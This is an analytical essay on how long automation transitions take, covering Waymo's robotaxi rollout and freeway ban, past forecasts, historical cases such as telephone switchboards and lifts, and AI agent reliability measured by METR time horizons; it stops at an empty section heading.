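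Karpathy has argued that such help makes driverless cars look more independent than they are, because the companies have moved the person out of sight instead of removing them, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. A rough calculation suggests that very little human labour remains in the driving itself. Suppose each stop takes five minutes of remote staff time and the cars average 15 miles an hour (both invented figures). Remote staff would spend about 150 hours a day helping cars in California, or 0.6% of the roughly 24,000 hours human drivers would need to cover the same distance. This leaves out the time staff spend waiting for calls and the work of cleaning, charging and retrieving the cars, so Waymo's total saving in labour is smaller. But the driver's job is almost entirely gone, and it seems fair to call the work automated.

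Waymo's costs are harder to judge because Alphabet, which owns both Waymo and Google, reports Waymo's results together with those of other young businesses. Infobae reports that this group had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.50 lost for every dollar of revenue. Much of the loss may be spending on expansion, and some of it belongs to the other businesses. The figures don't show whether a Waymo ride in a mature city costs more than one with a human driver, but they don't support the claim that it is already cheaper.

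### The freeway ban

Dickmanns demonstrated freeway driving in 1987, yet it is the part of the service that Waymo has had to suspend. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually fixes with a software update.

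The fix did not work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them. Waymo did not say when they would resume. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy on 20 November.

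Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. The company updated its software in late 2025 because the cars were passing stopped buses with flashing red lights, but The Straits Times reports that most of the known violations came after the update. In both cases, the cars were already carrying many paying passengers when they failed in a rare but important situation, and the first fix was not enough.

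### Other companies

Waymo is the most successful self-driving company, so its record makes the technology look easier than it was for most of the firms that tried. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona in 2023. That October, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber had already sold its self-driving division, and Ford and Volkswagen had shut down Argo AI, which they both backed.

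Tesla began driverless service later than Waymo and took a different approach, developing software for cars that ordinary drivers own and supervise. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026) lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa among the cities where Tesla offered driverless rides in September 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's service area in Houston was about 250 square miles in October. Area is a poor measure of a service's size, though, because a few cars can serve a large area badly.

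In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. A count for the United States alone therefore leaves out perhaps a third or more of the world's driverless rides.

### Driverless miles as a share of all driving

Waymo doesn't publish its national mileage for each quarter, but we can estimate it from the California figures. California accounts for up to 70% of Waymo's rides, if the national total is only a little over 500,000 a week. It has about half of Waymo's cars, based on Bloomberg's estimates for each city, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The 33.3 million miles driven in California therefore imply 48 to 67 million nationally in the quarter, or roughly 190 to 270 million a year. That is between 0.006% and 0.008%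 of the approximately 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, and nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger.

Waymo's share is much higher in San Francisco, where Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts appear below, guessed in 2026 that it had about 25% of the ride-hailing market. This indicates that many passengers will choose a driverless car when they have the option. The low national share indicates how few people have that option.

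### Ten years, forty years or unfinished

The same history gives very different durations, depending on the events at each end.

| Start | Finish | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Google completes its ten 100-mile routes, 2010 | Public driverless service near Phoenix, 2020 | 10 years |
| Google's project begins, 2009 | 50,000 paid driverless rides a week, 2024 | 15 years |
| Dickmanns's van on the autobahn, 1987 | Driverless service in ten US metropolitan areas, 2026 | 39 years |
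| Any of these | Half of all US driving | Unfinished |

The ten-year figure is the time that a rich and capable company needed to turn an impressive demonstration into a small public service, in a place it had chosen for its easy roads. The 39-year figure includes long stretches in which few people worked on the problem and their computers were very weak. It is a fair measure of the time since the first demonstration, but a poor guide to how long a well-funded effort takes. Karpathy also counts from the 1980s but sets a much later finish, when people no longer need a driving licence. He said in 2025 that this point was not near.

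None of these figures measures transition length as defined for remote work, the time from 10% to 90%. Driving hasn't reached 10% by any national count, so its history covers only the years before the main transition and can't show whether the final stages of automation are slow or fast. The US share, at 0.007%, would have to double between ten and eleven times to reach 10%. That would take about six years at the pace of 2024 to early 2026, a doubling every 6.6 months, and about eighteen years at California's latest pace of 50% a year.

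### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

The forecasts below come from people with very different knowledge and motives. Elon Musk runs Tesla, and Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project before co-founding Aurora, another self-driving company. Brooks and Christiano had no product to sell. Waymo appears twice, for a contract and for a target.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Main source of error |
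|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017 | Wrong by many years | Technology |
| Christiano, 2016: 60% chance of service in ten US cities by July 2023 | One clear case by then; ten in 2026 | Mostly rollout |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 62,000 minivans for its fleet | 4,488 vehicles, of other models | Technology, then rollout |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, general use over 30 to 50 | First part wrong; second part open | Rollout |
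| Musk, 2019: a million self-driving Teslas in 2020 | None | Technology |
| Brooks, 2019: no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020 | Right | None |
| Christiano, 2023: ten large cities in 2.5 years (median) | 2.6 to 3.2 years | Small |
| Waymo, February 2026: a million rides a week by the end of the year | Over 500,000 in late October | Rollout |

#### Christiano's bets

Christiano's forecasts are the most informative because he gave probabilities, bet money and later explained his mistakes. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, since almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

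He lost. In July 2023 he counted Phoenix as the first city that might qualify and thought San Francisco was close. The result depended slightly on the meaning of "available". One reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or seemed to have plans. But Cruise had a waiting list, and it offered many San Francisco customers rides only at night and in half the city.

Christiano later thought he should have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he concluded that experts' scepticism reflects obstacles they can't easily put into words. But he also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. Somebody who said 30% in 2016 gave a 70% chance to what happened, while Christiano gave it 40%, so the outcome is only weak evidence, at 1.75 to 1, for the more cautious forecast. Losing a dozen bets doesn't strengthen that evidence, because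 they were all on the same event.

The size of the delay is more informative than the lost bet. Self-driving cars took about ten years from April 2016 to reach ten cities, instead of the seven and a quarter the bet allowed. That error is large for someone planning a business, but small compared with the disagreement over remote work, which some people now expect to be automated within a few years and others only after several decades.

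When a reader asked for a new forecast in 2023, Christiano gave a median of 2.5 years for a self-driving service open to the public in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He gave 3.5 years for a service that also covered more than half the commutes in each city. Within a minute of posting these numbers, he had raised the first by half a year and the second by a full year, and he cited the changes as a sign of how unstable the numbers were.

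The first estimate was nevertheless very good. It pointed to January 2026, and Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in late February. If only areas where people can ride without an invitation count, Waymo reached ten in October, about 3.2 years after the forecast was made. In addition to six older areas, Waymo opened its Nashville service to the public in April, as UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reports, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The stricter version of the forecast falls due in January 2027 and will probably fail, because Waymo's San Diego zone was only about 50 square miles when it opened in September and the freeway suspension makes many commutes slow or impractical.

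Looking back in 2026, Christiano wrote that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, although slower than his own central expectation. His account is a useful correction to the common view that everyone was too optimistic, but it rests on his memory of conversations, and he was looking for people who would bet against him. Companies' public forecasts in 2016 were much more optimistic. Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. The engineers Christiano spoke to may have been sceptical while executives with products to promote were not.

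#### Urmson, Musk and Brooks

People often cite Urmson's "30 to 50 years" as evidence that an insider had given up on driverless cars. Brooks used it that way in 2019, reading it as a forecast for cars that could drive anywhere. A commenter under Brooks's essay collected Urmson's fuller statements from the same period. In them, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of gradually wider adoption. In one interview, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within those five years.

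The small deployments in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles came on time, but the tens of thousands of vehicles did not. Waymo still had only about 2,000 in August 2025. Urmson's long-range forecast remains plausible. Suppose it means that driverless cars will do half of US driving at some point between 2049 and 2069. If their share follows a logistic curve from 0.007% in 2026, the ratio of driverless to other driving must grow by about 52% a year to reach that point in 2049, or by about 25% a year to reach it in 2069. California's driverless ridership grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. If the whole country kept up that pace, Urmson's early date would be nearly right. His earlier hope that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence was far too optimistic.

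Musk's forecasts were repeatedly too early. The journalist Victor Luckerson, in a passage that Brooks quotes, lists complete autonomy by 2017, a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by 2017, and cars in which people could safely sleep by about 2019. In 2019 Musk promised that within the following year there would be a million cars that nobody needed to watch. His predicted dates stayed about one or two years away as time passed. Tesla's driverless taxis did eventually appear, so his claims were right in their general direction, but a forecaster in 2016 would have learned almost nothing from his dates.

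Brooks replied to the 2019 promise by predicting that, on the last day of 2020, no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public where they chose to go, without a safety driver, on ordinary streets shared with human drivers. He also dismissed the idea that the industry would have tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers by 2021. Both forecasts were correct. His broader doubt about seeing autonomous cars on the roads "in the next few years" was slightly too pessimistic, because Waymo opened its Phoenix service 17 months later. That service covered too small an area to meet his requirement that a real taxi go anywhere an ordinary one does.

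### Technology or rollout

Waymo took four and a half years from April 2016 to offer the public a driverless service anywhere, and another five and a half to expand from one metropolitan area to Christiano's ten. Technology was the main cause of the first delay. The second involved permits, vehicles, depots, money and a pandemic that cut demand for shared rides. In 2023 Christiano judged that technology and regulation were mature enough for deployment, and that the date of the tenth city therefore depended on many smaller events.

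Waymo's order for minivans went wrong at the first stage. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited when Fiat Chrysler announced the deal in May 2018, because he believed self-driving was about to become a large business. But Waymo had a fleet of only about 600 in 2020 because its software was not ready for more. The supply of vehicles can't explain the small fleet, since Waymo had also arranged to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. The words "up to" also meant that Waymo had committed to much less than the headline suggested. Anyone who treated the order as a forecast mistook the maximum for the expected number.

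The two kinds of error are hard to separate once a service has started, because entering a new place can reveal something the software can't do. The freeway ban set back the rollout, but the regulator imposed it because the cars kept entering closed lanes. The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's target of a million rides a week. SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026) quotes Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, as saying in February that Waymo was on track to reach it by the end of 2026. Waymo was providing about 500,000 rides a week in March, so it had to double that in roughly nine months, a somewhat slower pace than the doubling every 6.6 months of the previous two years. In late October, two weeks before the freeway ban, it was still reporting "more than 500,000", a minimum that may hide some growth.

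## How long other automated work took

Since driving is still far short of 10%, a forecaster needs other cases to estimate how long a transition takes. Those past cases are the reference class, and how fast they changed is the base rate. The table covers eight jobs that machines took over, or that people expected them to take over.

| Work | First working demonstration | First regular unattended service | 10% replaced | 50% | 90% |
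|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operators, US | Push-button designs, 1886–1895 | Houses and small apartment buildings, about 1900 | About 1955 | About 1966 | After 1970 |
| Telephone operators, AT&T | 1889 | 1892 at a small independent company; 1919 at AT&T | Mid-1920s | About 1937 | About 1955 |
| Metro drivers, world | 1960s, with staff aboard | 1983, Lille | About 7% of track in 2018 | Not reached | Not reached |
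| Airline pilots | Autopilot 1914; automatic landing 1937 | None with passengers | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Drivers of mining haul trucks, world | Mid-1990s | 2008, a copper mine in Chile | Probably not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Human computers, who calculated by hand | Early 1940s | Late 1940s | No count | About 1960 | About 1970 |
| Translators | 1954 | 1997, free translation on the web | Depends on the count | Depends on the count | Depends on the count |
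| Radiologists | 1998, an aid for reading mammograms | 2022, approval in Europe for normal chest X-rays only | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Some of these dates are more reliable than others. The lift dates are interpolated from census counts of operators, and the telephone dates from the share of AT&T's network that used dialling. The dates for human computers are rough judgements, because no count of the occupation shows its decline.

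Airline flying is the clearest case of automation that never became unattended. Autopilots fly most of a long flight, and a British airliner landed automatically with paying passengers in 1965, yet airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. In translation, the automated share depends heavily on which work is counted. In 2016 Google said it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. If the world had 600,000 professional translators doing 2,500 words a day each (both rough assumptions), they produced 1.5 billion words a day, so machines were doing over 98% of all translation. But hardly anyone would have paid a person to translate most of those words. The automated share of the work that translators used to do is far lower, and nobody seems to know what it is.

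### Why AT&T took decades

Telephone switchboards are the best-documented case. Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a board. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this job. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened its first dial exchange in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in June 1978.

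Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why this took 90 years. AT&T knew about the invention and had money, skilled managers and its own equipment factory. It also had a strong motive, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 telephones has over a billion possible connections. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire.

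Part of the delay was technical. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings, and mechanical switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. That year AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt the switches in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

The rest of the business also depended on operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. AT&T had to supply new handsets and directories, retrain its customers, change its accounts and get regulators to approve new prices. It also had to change telephone numbers. Callers in big cities had asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until someone had the idea of printing letters beside the digits.

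Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company in this position might automate nothing. Suppose every activity in the business combines its own task with a shared one, such as connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and doing both tasks the same way, whether by hand or by machine, lowers it by a further β. The starting cost is 1. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the costs are:

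| What the company automates | Cost per activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| The shared task only | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

Full automation would save almost a quarter of the cost, but automating only the shared task makes the company worse off. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2, even if the machine is free. A company in this position gains nothing from automating until it can change many things at once, and an outsider could easily mistake the wait for a failure of the technology.

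Once it started, AT&T moved fairly quickly at first. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% in about 1955. The same curve reaches 10% in about 1917, before AT&T had any dial exchanges, so the real rise began later and more steeply than the curve shows. Going from 10% to 90% probably took about 30 years.

The remaining delay came mostly from small towns. Because connections grow with the square of the number of subscribers, a city with ten times as many telephones as a town would save roughly a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones. The Depression and the Second World War, which Feigenbaum and Gross considered as explanations, were too short to account for the delay.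 Monopoly doesn't seem to explain it either. Regulation rewarded AT&T for buying equipment, and the state-run telephone services of Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years from their first automatic exchange to the end of manual service.

A city's exchange usually switched over in one night, and the number of telephone operators there fell by nearly half. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* puts the fall at 50% to 80% among the young, white, American-born women AT&T mainly hired. Later generations found other work, but Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work a decade later. So a transition that takes 30 years nationally can still give an individual worker very little time to adjust.

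### Lifts without operators

Lifts followed a similar pattern, but automatic ones took even longer to replace operators. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an 1891 design with a button for each floor, as in modern lifts. By about 1900, people were using automatic lifts in private houses and small apartment buildings. Yet the U.S. Census Bureau counted about 41,000 lift operators in 1920 and 97,000 in 1950, half a century after automatic lifts had come into use.

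The early automatic lifts couldn't handle a busy building. According to Gray, the architectural historian who wrote the Elevator World series, they answered one call at a time and accepted no others until the passenger had got out and shut the doors. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the leading manufacturer, designed a lift that stored several calls and collected passengers along the way. But passengers still had to work the doors, and Otis sold a version with an operator for busier buildings. Some owners had an operator run the lift at rush hour and let it run automatically for the rest of the day.

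Public distrust probably mattered too. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) described early passengers who stepped into a driverless lift, saw no operator and walked straight out. A 1945 strike by New York's lift operators gave building owners a reason to reconsider driverless lifts.

Around 1950 Otis introduced electronic controls that could manage a group of lifts through the morning and evening rush. Time's *Goods & Services* reported the company's claim that this made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time, and that it cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators. Owners of existing buildings, however, had to pay for a replacement. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts by the end of 1965, and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. Nationally, the number of operators fell to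 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. If it continued to fall at the pace of the 1960s, it would have been 90% below its peak by the late 1980s, about 33 years after it had fallen by 10%. These figures slightly understate the speed of the change, since the number of lifts was growing.

Automatic lifts and switchboards spread much faster once they suited the largest users. Half of lift operators' jobs had disappeared about 66 years after the first automatic lifts, but only 16 years after Otis's electronic controls. AT&T was halfway through automating its service about 45 years after the first automatic exchange, but only 18 years after its own first one. Someone who counted from the first unattended service would have expected slow change and been surprised by its speed in the 1950s. Forecasts for remote work therefore depend heavily on whether AI is at the stage of the early automatic lifts,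 which suited apartment houses, or the later ones, which suited offices. Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest that AI is at the earlier stage for most jobs.

### Radiology after 2016

The best-known forecast of automation in information work is about radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". As quoted in The New Republic, he considered it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

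The ten years have now passed, and the United States has more radiologists than before. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that their number had grown by about 10% in a decade and there was a huge shortage. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

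Hinton's forecast was plainly wrong about jobs. He has since said he meant only image analysis, and if so, the employment figures are much weaker evidence against him. If AI had let each radiologist read 30% more scans while demand for scans rose by 43% (both invented figures), the number of radiologists would still have grown by 10%. An article in The New Republic offers stronger evidence. Eight years after the talk, a writer in the field argued there that AI still couldn't do what a radiologist does, and that some centres had backlogs of months. A hospital with a backlog that long would have good reason to let AI read scans alone if it could.

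Gans, an economist in the audience, found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. In a later book, he and his co-authors listed five roles that people would keep for at least some years, including choosing which image to take, using images during a procedure, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it when the doctor has information the machine lacks. Hinton mistakenly treated the most visible task as the whole occupation and overlooked these duties. A bookkeeper's job also includes duties of this kind, beyond the bookkeeping tasks.

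Radiology also shows how a forecast can affect the outcome. The New Republic's writer knew people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many people did this, the forecast made the shortage of radiologists worse. But the number of radiologists grew anyway, so people avoiding the field can't be the main reason radiologists are still employed.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Histories of automation tend to describe changes that finished. A forecaster who uses only finished changes will underestimate how long automation takes, because slow cases are more likely to be still under way. The lift operator is particularly misleading as a sole example, because it was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 census that the economist James Bessen found automation had eliminated, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*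 (2017). Others, such as telegraph operators, disappeared because their service became obsolete.

But one in 270 would be far too low an estimate of the chance that AI completely automates an occupation. Most of those occupations were never candidates for complete automation, because nobody had built a machine that could do the job. Bessen's count also leaves out occupations that lost most of their workers but survived. A fairer reference class is jobs that a machine has started to do unattended somewhere, whether or not use of the machine has spread.

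An unfinished case still gives a minimum duration. Driverless metros have run since 1983 but don't yet cover half of the world's metro track, so their duration is at least 43 years. Statisticians call such a case censored. The list below gives the time from the first regular unattended service until half the work was automated, with a plus sign for unfinished cases. It adds driving and leaves out pilots, because regular unattended flights haven't begun. Translation counts as unfinished because no data show that machines do half of the work translators used to do.

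| Work | Years to half replaced |
|---|---|
| Radiology | 4+ |
| Driving | 6+ |
| Human computers | About 12 |
| Mining haul trucks | 18+ |
| Translation | 29+ |
| Metros | 43+ |
| Switchboards | 45 |
| Lifts | 66 |

The standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, tracks the share of cases still below half. Each time a case reaches half, the method multiplies that share by the fraction of cases then under observation that did not. Radiology and driving have been going for less than 12 years, so they drop out before any case reaches half. At 12 years, one of the six remaining cases reaches half, leaving a share of 5/6, or 83%. The next case reaches half at 45 years, when only switchboards and lifts remain, so the share falls to 83% × 1/2, or 42%. This is below 50%, so the estimated median is 45 years.

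Two common mistakes make transitions look faster. Treating every unfinished case as if it had finished today gives a median of 23.5 years. Using only the three finished cases happens to give the right median, but it puts the chance of a transition taking less than 20 years at 33% (one case in three), compared with 17% in the full calculation.

The median of 45 years is fragile, because it depends on two American machines from before the computer age and on the start dates chosen. If lifts are measured from the electronic controls of 1950 and switchboards from AT&T's first dial exchange, their durations become 16 and 18 years, and the estimated median falls to 18. The median also excludes pilots, so it understates how long the whole process takes. Aircraft have been able to land themselves since 1937, but 89 years later no airline carries passengers without a pilot.

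The time from invention to a small unattended service varies just as widely. It was 3 years for switchboards, about 14 for lifts, 24 for radiology and 43 for translation. A forecaster should estimate this delay separately because, as with Waymo, it depends mainly on whether the machine works well enough, while cost and reorganisation matter more once the service is running.

### New buildings and copied software

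If equipment caused most of the delay, these cases are a poor guide to how fast remote work will be automated. AT&T had to build exchanges, building owners had to replace lifts, and mining companies must buy or convert trucks that cost millions of dollars each. But once an AI system can do a job, its developer can offer it to every firm with an internet connection on the same day.

Economists who expect a slow transition often cite factory electrification, an example the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1990. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly four fifths in 1929. A logistic curve through those figures takes about 33 years to go from 10% to 90%, close to the times for lifts and switchboards.

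Electric motors were available long before most factories used them well. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. Few wanted to demolish a factory that still made money, and much of the change therefore came only when new factories were built.

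Electrification is weaker evidence for the slow view than its frequent use suggests. It also required a great deal of construction, so it can't show how long reorganisation takes when there is nothing to build. The AT&T study is more helpful because it partly separates reorganisation from installing equipment. New numbers, billing and customer training were organisational tasks, and an office that hands work to AI will face similar ones. But the long delay in small towns came from the cost of equipping each exchange. That cost mostly doesn't apply to AI software, since a three-person accounting firm can rent the same model as a bank.

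Feigenbaum and Gross also note that some technologies spread fast because they fit into existing work. Farmers could plant hybrid seed corn without changing how they farmed. Companies adopted AI fairly quickly to detect card fraud and recommend products, because the software returns an answer and the surrounding business stays the same. Some remote tasks, such as translating a product manual, fit into existing work in the same way, but others, such as managing a research centre's finances, do not.

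Financial exchanges are a useful test because automating them takes very little construction. In early 1997 most trading in Bund futures, contracts on German government bonds, took place in London, where traders shouted and signalled to each other in a pit. A German exchange had offered the same contract since 1990, with a computer matching the orders. It overtook London around the beginning of 1998 and had nearly all the trade by the end of that year. Trading thus moved almost entirely from the pit to the computer in under two years, after roughly seven years in which the computer had the smaller share.

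The Bund contract's move to electronic trading shows that large changes in how people work don't have to take decades. But it involved only one contract on two exchanges, and traders had a strong reason to move together because each wanted to trade where the others did. It was more like one city's change to dial telephones than the whole country's. The Toronto Stock Exchange introduced computerised trading in 1977 and didn't close its floor until 1997, although it had no more construction to do than the German exchange.

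Restricting the reference class to information work lowers the median time to half replaced from 45 years to 12. That estimate rests on only four cases: radiology (4+ years), Bund futures (7), human computers (12) and translation (29+). The Bund was chosen because it was fast. Replacing it with the Toronto exchange, and counting the full 20 years until its trading floor closed, raises the median to 20.

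Remote work also differs from every case in the table because it consists of hundreds of occupations. Its automation can't reach 90% overall until most of the slow occupations have changed, which suggests a longer transition than for a typical single occupation. But one AI model may improve at bookkeeping, translation and programming together, whereas engineers had to invent the automatic lift and the telephone switch separately. The historical cases don't show which effect is larger. They support a starting range of about 12 to 45 years from the first regular unattended service to the halfway point of replacement, and the lower half of that range seems more plausible for work that needs only software.

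## How reliable a system must be to work unattended

That historical range starts from the first regular unattended service, so a forecaster also has to estimate when AI will be reliable enough to provide such a service. A system that usually succeeds may still be far from that point. Karpathy described the problem to Patel as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, and that more remained.

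Each additional nine in a system's reliability cuts failures tenfold. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% reduces failures by the same factor as going from 90% to 99%, even though it is a much smaller step in percentage points. Suppose an AI system posts 500 entries a month for a bookkeeping client, and errors occur at random.

| Entries posted correctly | Average wrong entries a month | Months with no wrong entry |
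|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | Practically none |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

A system that handles 99.9% of entries correctly therefore gets through fewer than 90% of months without an error. A claim that AI is "99% reliable" means little unless we know whether the 99% refers to entries, months or whole jobs.

### The half-life of an AI agent

The same arithmetic explains why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on software tasks fit fairly well with a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a skilled human.

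Suppose the agent gets through each hour of work with probability s, and one failure anywhere ruins the task. It then completes a task of t hours with probability s^t. The 50% time horizon, H, is the length at which this probability is one half, so s = 2^(−1/H), and the success rate on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

The horizon H behaves like a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task an agent can complete with probability p has length t = H × ln(1/p) / ln 2. The table applies this formula to a horizon of 16 hours, the minimum METR reported for the leading AI system in spring 2026.

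| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of H | Longest task if H is 16 hours | Doublings until it reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 2.7 |
| 95% | 0.074 | 71 minutes | 3.8 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds | 9.4 |

So an agent that succeeds half the time on two-day tasks could be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in its November update that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes.

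The formula also implies how long each step in Karpathy's march of nines should take. Beyond 99%, each further nine cuts the length of the longest task a system can do at that reliability by a factor of ten, and recovering that length takes 3.3 doublings. If the doubling time is steady, every nine takes the same number of months. Ord estimated about two years per nine, using the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to METR's recent estimates, each nine takes 13 months, and the six doublings needed to go from a 50% to a 99% success rate take about two years. The march of nines therefore supports long forecasts only if AI progress is slow or the work needs many nines.

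### Measured reliability falls short of the formula

METR's 80% horizons allow a partial check of the half-life formula, which predicts that they are about 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured one was 15. One such gap could be noise, but the wider pattern suggests that agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than the formula implies. METR had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons confidently, so any 99% horizon is an extrapolation that depends on which curve the forecaster extends.

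In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k). This is the half-life formula when k is 1, and the failure rate falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. METR uses a different curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), which fits the data about equally well. The two curves nearly match around the 50% horizon but imply very different 99% horizons.

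| Curve, with H at 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings until the 99% horizon reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life formula | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 6.1 |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of H | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 6.6 |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a sixth of H | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 8.6 |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 10.2 |

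At four months per doubling, the gap takes 2 to 3.5 years to close. Ord slightly prefers the formula with the falling failure rate, but he regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

The gap may be easier to close than the table implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks were for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. They conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the 99% horizons above lie in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, so a modest gain in ability might take an agent from 99% success on 2-minute tasks to 99% success on 30-minute tasks.

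### When an agent repairs its mistakes

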